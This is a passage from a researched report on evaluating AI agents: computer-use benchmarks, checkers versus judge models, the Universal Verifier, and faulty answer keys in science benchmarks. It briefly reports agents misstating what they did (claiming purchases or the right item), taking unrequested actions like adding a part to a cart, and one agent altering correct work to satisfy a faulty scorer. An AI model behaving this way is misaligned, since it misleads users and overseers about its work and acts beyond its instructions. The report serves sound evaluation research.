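With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 scored more than twice as high as Claude Opus 4.7, and with 500 the two were practically equal. But GPT-5.5 could take several actions in each step, while Claude Opus 4.7 took one at a time in these runs, so the same limit allowed them different amounts of work. A limit on time or money would be easier to justify to someone who wants to use the agent. The builders report that Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $7,800 for all 108 tasks.

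### The newest scores

Partial scores rose quickly over the summer. By early September 2026, Yutori listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%, all with 500 steps. That is a gain of 23 points in under three months. Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models in November, so the best agents probably score higher now.

These scores don't show how many tasks the agents finished. Epoch AI charts full completion, but it takes its figures from the official leaderboard, which had not changed since 25 June when Yutori compiled its list. Full completion can't be inferred from partial scores. In the June results, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score when both could take several actions per step (49.5% and 48.9%), but they fully completed 13.0% and 18.2% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 must have completed about 61% of the tasks if it still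 met 43% of the checkpoints on those it left unfinished, but only about 37% if it met 65%. Either would be a large improvement on 20.6%, but the difference would matter a great deal to an employer.

The setup also affects the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 65.7%, while Yutori lists the same model at 62.7%. OpenAI's figure comes from simulations of how long the agents take, in which GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Yutori's list also omits the benchmark version behind each score. The benchmark's builders label their releases by date, so naming the release with every published score would solve the problem of edited tasks.

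### Realism against repeatability

Live websites are realistic because their owners keep changing them, but those changes also make them poor tests. Self-hosted copies give every agent the same conditions, though OSWorld 2.0 acknowledges that agents may gradually learn the copies' quirks. Copies also don't change unless someone changes them, whereas in real work appointments move and rules get revised. Benchmark builders can add such changes deliberately, but they then have to make sure that a faulty change isn't what causes an agent to fail.

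Timing is the main difficulty in testing whether an agent notices that its information is out of date. Suppose a clinic moves an appointment to another building ten minutes into every run. A fast agent has already booked, and a slow one hasn't looked up the location yet, so neither has to notice the change. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) instead ties the change to what the agent has seen. Its system waits until the website has shown the old location, then changes the location once, at the agent's next booking request. Every agent therefore faces the same problem, even though the change comes at a different time in each run.

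Before any agent runs, EnvOS checks that the change happens at the right point and affects nothing else. A simple script must complete the task, and a second script, written to make the mistake under study, must fail it. The checker must also reject records that Kadu and colleagues deliberately corrupted. After each run, EnvOS checks whether the test worked as planned before determining whether the agent succeeded.

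In the clinic task, Claude Opus 5 made 16 bookings under each of three conditions. When the confirmation page showed nothing extra, it succeeded in none. When the page showed a reminder to verify the location and a link to the original page, it succeeded in two, and it followed the link only once. When the page showed the current location, it succeeded in 15. The difference between the last two conditions remained significant after correction for all the tests in the study.

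The second task was to approve insurance claims by this rule:

approved amount = min(amount claimed − deductible, current limit)

If someone claims $900 with a deductible of $100 and the limit drops from $1,000 to $600 during the run, the right answer changes from $800 to $600. Claude Opus 5 looked up the policy again every time and approved all ten claims correctly without help. Claude Sonnet 5 got one right without help and nine when the approval page showed the current policy, but the difference was not significant after the same correction.

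The insurance instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, which hints that it could change, but the clinic task gives no such hint. The results therefore don't show that Claude Opus 5 is less careful with clinics than with insurance. A person who had looked up an address a few minutes earlier might not check it again either, but Kadu and colleagues didn't test any people. The clinic results are better evidence about how to design a confirmation page than about the agent's competence.

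Kadu and colleagues report that their checks and audits found 11 defects in their own test, including errors in the timing of changes, in what the agent received and in scoring. Seven were in code that had already produced verdicts on agents' runs. Without the audits, some of those verdicts could have led to false claims about what the agents did.

The audits also miss some corrupted records. When another AI agent created 39 corrupted records from the rules of the test, EnvOS caught 25 and accepted 12 as clean. It also rejected three of 16 valid records. Kadu and colleagues dispute 19 of the expected verdicts in this exercise, so the true error rates are uncertain. Simple checks of the logs caught only four of the 39, which suggests the audits are worth the extra work even though they are far from complete.

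It is hard to check a large benchmark this thoroughly. EnvOS covers two workflows, and its agents use a simplified browser that supplies text as well as screenshots. Kadu and colleagues planned a version of the insurance task with screenshots only, but cancelled it before any agent ran because some pages didn't fit on the screen and some values were illegible. OSWorld 2.0 has far more variety, and its audits covered whole tasks, but it has only ten tasks in which the information changes. For now, a builder with a fixed budget has to choose between many realistic tasks and a few whose failures are easier to explain.

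## Deciding whether a computer-use agent succeeded

When a run ends, a scorer has to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. The scorer can be a checker, which looks only at the final state, or a judge model, which reads the trajectory, often including the agent's own comments. Checkers tend to err by rejecting good work, and judge models by accepting bad work.

Many benchmark builders haven't measured how often this happens. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 report no measure of agreement between scorers that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. The 26 include the original papers on OSWorld and on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites. Caban picked the papers partly to illustrate different faults, so the share across the field may be lower.

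### The typical error of each

In one WebArena task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that names the right park in a full sentence. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a general weakness in such checkers. Builders usually write them before seeing many solutions, and can't foresee every valid one.

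Checkers sometimes pass bad work too. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers of several agent benchmarks and dropped 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on the command line, because that benchmark's checker counted skipped tests as passed.

Judge models often accept the agent's account of what it did. In one run that Lù and colleagues describe, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge reported that the agent had bought it. In another run, the agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened an item in the first row but wrote that it had opened the right one, and the judge agreed.

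Screenshots can also mislead a judge that ignores the agent's comments. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a spreadsheet looks almost right when an agent types two values into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells. A checker that reads the file finds this mistake immediately.

### An audit of 150 failures

Dong and colleagues measured how often benchmarks wrongly fail an agent. They took 150 public runs that had been scored as failures, 57 from OSWorld and 93 from four web benchmarks. Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed each complete run and decided whether the agent had really failed, the checker had rejected a correct result, the task was broken, or the evidence was insufficient to tell.

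Two groups of people then labelled 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers. These included all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. Dong and colleagues kept the groups' answer where they agreed and used a majority vote where they didn't. For the other 46 runs, they used the answer that both models had given.

They concluded that 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%.

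| Benchmark | Runs | Wrong verdicts | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 |
| WebArena (self-hosted sites) | 23 | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 23 | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 |
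| All | 150 | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 |

The errors depend on how each benchmark works. WebArena's text matching rejected correct answers. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a bot check from another. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. If one in ten of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would still contain no wrong ones about 8% of the time.

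The confidence interval also leaves out the uncertainty from disagreement among reviewers. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, 7.7% of verdicts were wrong by Claude Sonnet's labels and 20.2% by those of one human group. The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of these runs (kappa 0.59). The set deliberately included the hardest cases, so agreement on ordinary runs is probably higher.

Without the screenshots, the two models found only 8 and 6 cases of rejected correct work, instead of 14 and 10.

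Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so the audit doesn't measure how many passes were undeserved. This makes it unsafe to correct scores upwards. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. At the audit's rates, about four of its 40 failures were really successes and about two came from broken tasks. Correcting for both would raise its score to roughly 66%. But if one in ten of its passes was also undeserved, the corrected score would be 59%, close to the original.

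### Why the agents really failed

The most common cause of the 122 real failures was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 36. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing no results. In another 20 failures, the agent got stuck on a plan that couldn't work, and in 18 it violated the instructions. Only nine were mainly due to clicking in the wrong place or choosing the wrong control, which had been one of the main problems for the first agents on OSWorld.

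Agreement between the two judge models was much lower for causes (kappa of 0.41) than for verdicts (0.71), so this breakdown is approximate. Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could detect the most common failure by looking for repeated actions that leave the screenshot unchanged. They haven't tested this, and slow-loading pages could trigger false alarms.

### Why small differences near the top mean little

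A broken task fails every agent, however good. If 5 of 100 tasks are impossible, they make up a growing share of the failures as agents improve:

| Tasks passed, of 100 | Failures | Share of failures due to the broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 10% |
| 80 | 20 | 25% |
| 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 95 | 5 | 100% |

A checker that rejects some correct work lowers the scores of better systems more, as with GenEval's scorer. If it rejects 5% of correct solutions, an agent that solves half the tasks loses 2.5 points, and one that solves 90% loses 4.5.

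The 15.3% figure therefore depends on the agents tested. The web runs in the audit came from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which genuinely failed many tasks. On the same tasks, with the same checkers, the share of wrong verdicts would probably be higher for today's best agents.

This matters for OSWorld-Verified, where a leading model failed 14% of the tasks and Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of them. If half of those errors always caused correct work to be marked as failed, they would account for more than a third of the model's failures. A two- or three-point lead over another model could then depend on which one happened to produce the answer that a faulty checker accepted.

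Dong and colleagues recommend that builders replay a sample of tasks before release to confirm that they are solvable. They also recommend testing checkers on valid alternative solutions and publishing how often the checkers reject correct work.

### What experts concluded about 1,302 web runs

AgentRewardBench has evidence on both kinds of error. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, and Lù and colleagues compared these labels with the verdicts of the official checkers and 12 judge models. When a second expert relabelled some of the runs, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them.

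Lù and colleagues report precision, the share of passed runs that really succeeded, and recall, the share of successful runs that passed. The checkers had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%, so about one in six of the runs they passed had failed, and they missed 44% of the successful runs. GPT-4o, the most precise judge model, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

With a recall of 55.9%, the checkers missed 44% of the successes. Because the experts judged only about 27% of the runs successful, those missed successes made up about 15% of the runs the checkers failed. That is closer to the audit, in which 10.7% of failures were correct work that had been rejected. In the audit's 93 web runs, which came from the same collection, the share was 9%. The remaining difference could come from the mix of benchmarks or from stricter reviewers.

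A low agent success rate also lowers the judge models' precision. GPT-4o's precision and recall imply that it passed about 14% of the failed runs. If it made errors at the same rates on an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, its precision would be 96%, because there would be few failed runs to pass by mistake. But better agents may fail in ways that are harder to detect, which could raise the judge's error rate.

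The errors also differed between agents, so they could change the ranking. On WebArena, the three ways of scoring gave these success rates:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The checkers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate 24 points lower than the experts did, but gave Qwen2.5-VL one only 4 points lower. The judge's rate for Qwen2.5-VL was 19 points higher than the experts'. Both the checkers and the judge ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked it below. The experts' nine-point gap between those two agents could be due to chance, since each agent was scored on at most 100 tasks, but the difference between automatic and expert scores clearly varied by agent.

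### How the Universal Verifier scores a run

The Universal Verifier is a judge built from many separate calls to a language model and designed mainly to prevent undeserved passes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft Research developed it and tested it with help from Browserbase, a company that arranged some of the human labelling.

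A model first writes a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, a single call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to choose criteria that fitted what the agent had done. Early rubrics also contained requirements that nobody had asked for. When the task was to find a concert and some songs by its performers, the rubric required a ticket price and web links.

Next, a model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones for each criterion. Older judges often look at many screenshots at once, which makes the important one easy to miss, or at only the last few, which may not include it.

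The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text record and then with the screenshots. If the text and screenshots conflict, the verifier relies on the screenshots. In one run, an agent reported that an image captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the page it had visited showed 2.8%. The verifier caught the error, which a person could easily have missed.

A separate step checks for unrequested side effects. One agent, asked to compare shipping options for a car part, also added the part to the cart. Rubrics rarely cover such actions, because a task can go wrong in too many ways to list.

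The last scoring step is to decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. A typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

### Process and outcome scores

The verifier reports two scores. The outcome score is 1 if the agent achieved the user's goal and 0 if it did not. The process score measures how well the agent worked, given what the websites allowed it to do:

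process score = Σ points earned / Σ points available

Both sums include only the criteria that apply. For example, a task might ask the agent to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic ones are unavailable. If organic blueberries are in stock, both sums exclude the criterion for ordinary ones.

Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. Suppose the rubric gives 4 points for identifying the product, 3 for finding it on Amazon and 3 for proceeding with the purchase. The agent finds the right product, but Amazon requires a login that the user hasn't supplied. The agent reports this and stops.

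The agent loses no points for the login wall because it is outside the agent's control. Its process score is (4 + 3 + 3) / 10 = 1, and its outcome score is 0 because the user did not get the face wash. If the agent had misspelled the brand, as one did in a real run, it might have lost a point, for a process score of 0.9. If it had instead falsely claimed to have bought the face wash, it might have lost all 3 points for the purchase. Its process score would then be 0.7, below the 0.8 that Rosset and colleagues require for a process success.

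An agent also loses points only once for a mistake, even if later criteria depend on it. One agent had to find the band member with the longest last name and look up his net worth. It lost points for picking Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but lost no more for the lookup, because it found Timberlake's net worth correctly.

A user mainly needs the outcome score, while a developer needs both the outcome and process scores to distinguish failures caused by the agent from those caused by the website. The process score can be too high, though. In the face wash example, the agent gets 3 points for a purchase that nobody saw it make, and it might have chosen the wrong size or quantity after logging in.

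The choice between process and outcome scores can affect the reported success rate more than the choice of model. The same GPT-5 runs on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, had a process success rate of 63.5% and an outcome success rate of 39.9%. A published success rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which kind it is.

### How well the Universal Verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs, and annotators working through Browserbase labelled the other 106. The table compares the verifier's outcome scores with those of two older judges, WebJudge and the one built for the WebVoyager benchmark. "FP" is the share of failed runs that a judge marked as successful, and "FN" is the share of successful runs that it marked as failed.

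| Judge | In-house FP | In-house FN | In-house kappa | Browserbase FP | Browserbase FN | Browserbase kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

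The Universal Verifier passed very few failed runs, but it also rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. Its newer model accounts for only part of its advantage over older judges. When Rosset and colleagues ran the older judges on GPT-5.2 too, those judges passed fewer failed runs than before but rejected more successful ones, and they still agreed with people much less than the Universal Verifier did.

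Both sets of labels somewhat favour the Universal Verifier. Its designer refined it over 32 experiments by measuring its agreement with the in-house labels, so those 140 runs aren't an independent test. The Browserbase annotators gave their labels in a second round, after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons.

In the first round, before the annotators saw the verifier's verdict, its kappa with them was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57. For outcomes on the Browserbase runs, only the second round supports Rosset and colleagues' claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. The low false positive rate is better supported, since it was 5% even in the first round.

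Some of the annotators' changes were clearly improvements. Of the 34 outcome judgments they changed, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator had passed an agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911, then noticed a cheaper one in the search results. The second-round labels may therefore be more accurate, but they can't measure how well the verifier agrees with people who haven't seen its reasons.

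A judge that rarely passes failed attempts can still report a success rate that is too low. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the Universal Verifier gave GPT-5 an outcome success rate of 48.6%, compared with 62.0% from the benchmark's own judge. If the Universal Verifier had the same error rates on GPT-5 as in the Browserbase column of the table, the true success rate would be about 67%. Its error rates on GPT-5 may well be different, but the lower success rate is not necessarily more accurate.

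Human labels depend on the instructions too. A member of Rosset's team reviewed 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful and considered eight to be failures. In one of the eight, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

### Coded checks compared with judge models

OpenComputer is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. AI agents write code that can read each program's files, settings and other data, and the benchmark includes a task only if such code can check the result. On 120 runs that people also scored, the coded checks agreed with the human verdict on 113, and a judge model agreed with it on 95. Judge models had particular trouble when the evidence had scrolled off the screen, for example in a terminal.

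The comparison favours coded checks because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that code couldn't fully check. In a diagram, for instance, code can find the boxes and arrows but may be unable to check whether an arrow connects the right two boxes.

A judge model also helped improve the coded checks. Wei and colleagues had an AI evaluator review 450 practice runs, and its results differed from those of the coded checks at least once in 159 of them. The coded checks were at fault in 76 cases, and the system repaired 68. Before the repairs, the checks' agreement with people was 85.2%, only six points better than the judge model's. The repairs raised it to 94.1%.

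Coded checks in a similar system matched people's judgments less often. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports agreement on 84.0% of 400 runs, with a kappa of 0.64. The disagreements came mostly from checks that covered only part of the task or couldn't read all of the program's data.

OpenComputer's judge worked from screenshots while the coded checks read the underlying data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of evidence and method. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave both methods the same evidence. Its 97 tasks use four web services, including the project tracker Linear and the file store Box. A DeepSeek model either wrote a reusable checking program or judged each result separately. In both cases, it could query the service's data from before and after the run.

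For tasks that involve a collection of items, Ning and colleagues planted errors in otherwise correct results. The programs accepted 3.5% of these faulty results, and the judge accepted 31.7%. But the programs accepted only 77.8% of the correct results, compared with 98.6% for the judge. So even when a judge can read the underlying data, it still accepts more faulty results than programs do, and programs still reject more correct ones. One likely reason is that a program checks every item in a list, while a model may skip some.

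The judge did better on results that agents had produced naturally. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 99.0%, compared with 92.1% for the programs. Planted errors help find weaknesses in a scorer, but they don't show how often it will be wrong in normal use.

The programs took a median of 0.58 seconds per check, compared with 20.69 seconds for the judge. After 10 to 12 checks, a program had typically saved enough in fees to cover the cost of writing it.

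A reusable program for checking an agent's work can fail when the starting data change. One task asked the agent to reassign a garden plot and keep its initial status. One program had stored the original status, "Active", instead of looking it up. When the plot started as "Dormant", the program rejected agents that kept it dormant and accepted one that changed it to "Active". Of the 172 programs that judged every original result correctly, 163 still did after the data changed.

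Scoring errors can do more damage when an agent acts on them. In one of Ning and colleagues' tests, the scoring program rejected an agent's correct assignment of issues to a team. The agent learned only that its work had not been accepted, so it moved two issues to the wrong team, and the program accepted the result.

### Choosing a scorer

A coded checker is usually the better choice when the builder can describe every acceptable result and success leaves data that a program can read. It suits fixed benchmarks, where evaluators run the same tasks many times. A judge model is better when the answer is free text, when success depends on how something looks, or when the task uses a live website whose database the evaluator can't inspect.

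The best choice of scorer also depends on how the score will be used. A developer who uses successful runs as training data should prefer a scorer with few false positives, such as the Universal Verifier, because the agent would otherwise learn from failed runs. Someone testing whether an agent can do something dangerous should worry more about false negatives, because they make the agent seem less capable than it is.

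Evaluators can also combine the two methods. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that examines both the screen and the stored data after a run and can decline to give a verdict. On OSWorld, it passed 13.9% of the failed runs, compared with 27.9% for a judge model and 25.9% for AI-written checkers. But it declined to decide on 22% of the runs, which people or another scorer would have to settle. The study also treated OSWorld's official checkers as correct, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in those checkers.

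Before using any scorer, evaluators should run it on at least one solution they know is correct. When Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checkers for tasks that don't use a screen, the checkers accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions. In the records they examined more closely, at least 88% of the wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that had rejected every solution they tested. Testing those checkers on one known correct solution would have exposed the problem. People still need to review samples of both passes and failures to find subtler errors.

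## Scientific questions with known answers

Responses to science questions with one known answer are easy to score, so evaluators avoid most of the problems they have with generated images and computer-use tasks. But the expert who wrote the answer key may have made a mistake. A correct response also doesn't show how the system reached it, which matters more now that evaluators ask agents to draw conclusions from real datasets.

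### How GPQA's builders filtered their questions

GPQA, from 2023, has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote them to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right after spending more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted access to the web.

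According to a post on NYU's website by one of GPQA's creators, two other experts in the same field and three non-experts tried each question. Across all the questions the team collected, the experts chose the question writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert's comments showed that they had made a mistake. Counting these as agreements raises the rate to about 74%, so up to 26% of the questions could have been faulty.

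The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond passed a stricter filter. Both experts had to choose the writer's answer, or one had to choose it while the other made a clear mistake, and most of the non-experts had to get it wrong. Some errors still got through. One question about quantum computing misused a technical term and contained a wrong formula, but a physicist could still work out the intended answer. A model can do the same, so GPQA's creator warns that gains among the highest scores may increasingly come from predicting the question writers' mistakes.

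GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark came out. Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, which means it missed seven or eight questions. Such a high score suggests that few of Diamond's official answers are wrong, unless models have learned to reproduce the errors, for example from leaked answers. The test can no longer rank the leading models, since the top three on Vals AI's list are less than two questions apart.

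### Why Humanity's Last Exam kept wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions in many subjects, including the sciences. The organisers ran each submitted question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. About 70,000 attempts yielded some 13,000 questions that the models failed, and these went to expert reviewers. The reviewers did not have to check a full solution if that would take more than five minutes. GPQA's budget, by comparison, allowed about two hours of paid time per question.

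This filter removes easy questions but keeps almost every question with a wrong key. If the key says B and the right answer is C, a model that answers C appears to fail, and the question looks hard. Suppose a share w of the submitted questions have wrong keys, and models fail a share f of the sound ones. If models never match a wrong key, then after the filter:

share of wrong keys = w / (w + (1 − w) × f)

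If w is 5% and f is 15%, the filter lets through about 19% of submissions, which is close to the real proportion, and 26% of those have wrong keys. The 5% is invented, and reviewers presumably removed some of the errors, but the example shows that filtering can increase a modest error rate fivefold. The problem gets worse as models improve. If they failed only 5% of the sound questions, 51% of the remaining questions would have wrong keys.

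GPQA's requirement that non-experts fail has the same weakness, but its builders also required experts to agree with the key.

### What audits of the answer keys found

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its literature agent and a group of experts compared each answer with published research. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research supported around half of the answers, and the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

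A contradicted answer isn't always wrong, since papers contradict each other. In their own review, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. When they relied on a single reviewer instead of a consensus, the estimate for the subset rose to 25%. Much of the difference between the two audits could therefore come from how the auditors settled disagreements. Even the lower estimates are high for a test on which developers report gains of a few points.

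In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed the whole exam, using expert reviews and repeated attempts by several models. They found 668 questions sound as written, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because they couldn't establish whether the question and answer were valid. In one chemistry question, wrong molecular masses made it impossible for three proteins and three lipids to add up to the stated total.

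The 1,143 repairs covered 46% of the exam, but many changed only the written explanation, which scorers don't use. The effect on scores gives a better estimate of how many questions produced wrong scores. GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on text-only questions whose wording or answer had changed, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on all text-only questions. Dividing the second gain by the first implies that repairs relevant to scoring covered about 26% of the questions, and most of the other models' results give almost the same share. Even a perfect model might therefore score only around 80% on the original exam.

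The repairs barely changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro led both before them, with 40.4%, and after, with 48.2%, and the other models kept their order except for one tie that the repairs broke. Wrong answer keys lowered every model's score by roughly similar amounts, unlike GenEval's faulty detector, which put the wrong image model ahead. But newer models probably score well above 40%, and faulty questions matter more as scores approach the maximum, as with the broken desktop tasks.

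Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find answer keys that might be wrong and to suggest corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but if they sometimes accepted a plausible wrong answer from the models, scores on the repaired version are too high. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained no more from the repairs than its competitors did.

### Questions set inside research projects

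Even with perfect answer keys, exam questions may be a poor measure of research ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) introduces the Scientific Discovery Evaluation. Experts described research scenarios from their own projects, then wrote questions about them. Colleagues checked the questions, most of which have a fixed answer. The evaluation contains 1,125 questions in 43 scenarios from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*.

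GPT-5 scored 0.86 on GPQA Diamond but between 0.60 and 0.75 on the new questions, depending on the field. The new questions could be harder or have more errors in their answer keys, so this drop alone doesn't show that research scenarios require a different ability. The differences between scenarios are more informative. A single score for chemistry would hide that GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones, but 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data. With about 26 questions per scenario on average, chance can't explain a gap that large.

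The leading models also tended to fail the same questions, often with the same wrong answer. The Decoder reports that the researchers attribute this to similar training data. Errors in the answer key would also produce this pattern, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. An expert could check for such errors by reviewing the questions on which every model gave the same rejected answer.

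The benchmark also includes eight projects in which a model proposes, tests and revises hypotheses. Scores on the questions didn't reliably predict success in these projects. Several models did badly on questions about the properties of certain metal compounds, but found the best compounds among millions of candidates. In planning chemical syntheses, models that had answered the questions well proposed routes that didn't work.

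OpenAI's FrontierScience, announced in December 2025, has separate Olympiad and Research tracks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *FrontierScience* that former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the Olympiad problems. Scientists who had PhDs or were working towards them wrote the Research problems, which are open-ended and might come up as part of a larger project. GPT-5.2 scored 77% on Olympiad and 25% on Research. The tracks differ in format as well as content, so the 52-point gap doesn't measure how much harder research is.

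GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are several generations old. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra set new records on a range of scientific evaluations, so the 2025 scores on both benchmarks probably understate what current models can do. Newer FrontierScience scores also need to be checked for the copying that Shao and colleagues found in agents with web access.

### Testing whether the answer came from the data

An agent without web access can still skip the intended work if it already knows the answer. Zhang and Li tested this in October 2026 in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, using questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on single-cell studies, which measure how active each gene is in individual cells. The agent gets a multiple-choice question, some background and the study's data files, and it can write and run code to analyse the data.

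For each question, Zhang and Li chose in advance a statistic that determines which option the data support. They then made three edited versions of the data:

- In the preserved version, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. The data still support the original answer.
- In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the answer, for example by deleting a gene. The data no longer settle the question.
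- In the reversed version, they changed the data to support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

They recalculated the statistic on every version to confirm that each edit had worked. They also rewrote all the files, including the originals, in one standard format, because an agent had discovered one of the swaps during development from a file name left in a compressed file's header.

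An agent that relies on the data should keep its answer in the preserved version, change it or report insufficient evidence in the withdrawn version, and switch to the newly supported option in the reversed version. Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of runs that answer correctly on the original data and respond properly to the last two edits:

EGA = P[ a(E) = c and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′ ]

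Here E is the original data, W the withdrawn version and R the reversed one. The agent's answer on a dataset is a( ), the answer key is c, and the reversed data support option c′. The term flag(W) is true if the agent states that the withdrawn data don't support an answer. Zhang and Li also report a strict variant that requires this statement, so an agent gets no credit for just switching to another guess. They measure responses to the preserved version separately.

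### One gene through every version

One question asks which gene marker "was used to identify endothelial cells in the human hamstring tendon". Endothelial cells line blood vessels. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the listed answer is PECAM1. The statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. In the original data, it is highest for PECAM1.

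Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the files, and reversed it by swapping the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 appeared to be the endothelial marker. The table shows the answers from all 16 runs. Biomni is a biomedical agent, here running Claude Sonnet 5.

| Agent (runs) | Original | Preserved | Withdrawn | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (3) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a warning that the data don't support it | PAX7 |
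| GPT-5.6 Terra (2) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (1), Claude Opus 5.5 (3), Claude Sonnet 5 (3), GPT-5.6 Sol (3), Biomni (1) | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

All 16 runs were correct on the original data, but only the three Haiku runs count towards EGA, so EGA is 3/16, or 19%. The two GPT-5.6 Terra runs that switched to PAX7 had used the data to some extent, but when PECAM1 was missing, they could still choose it by ruling out the other three genes, which are well-known markers of other cells. The remaining 11 runs answered PECAM1 regardless of what the data contained. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

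### Why one run can't settle the matter

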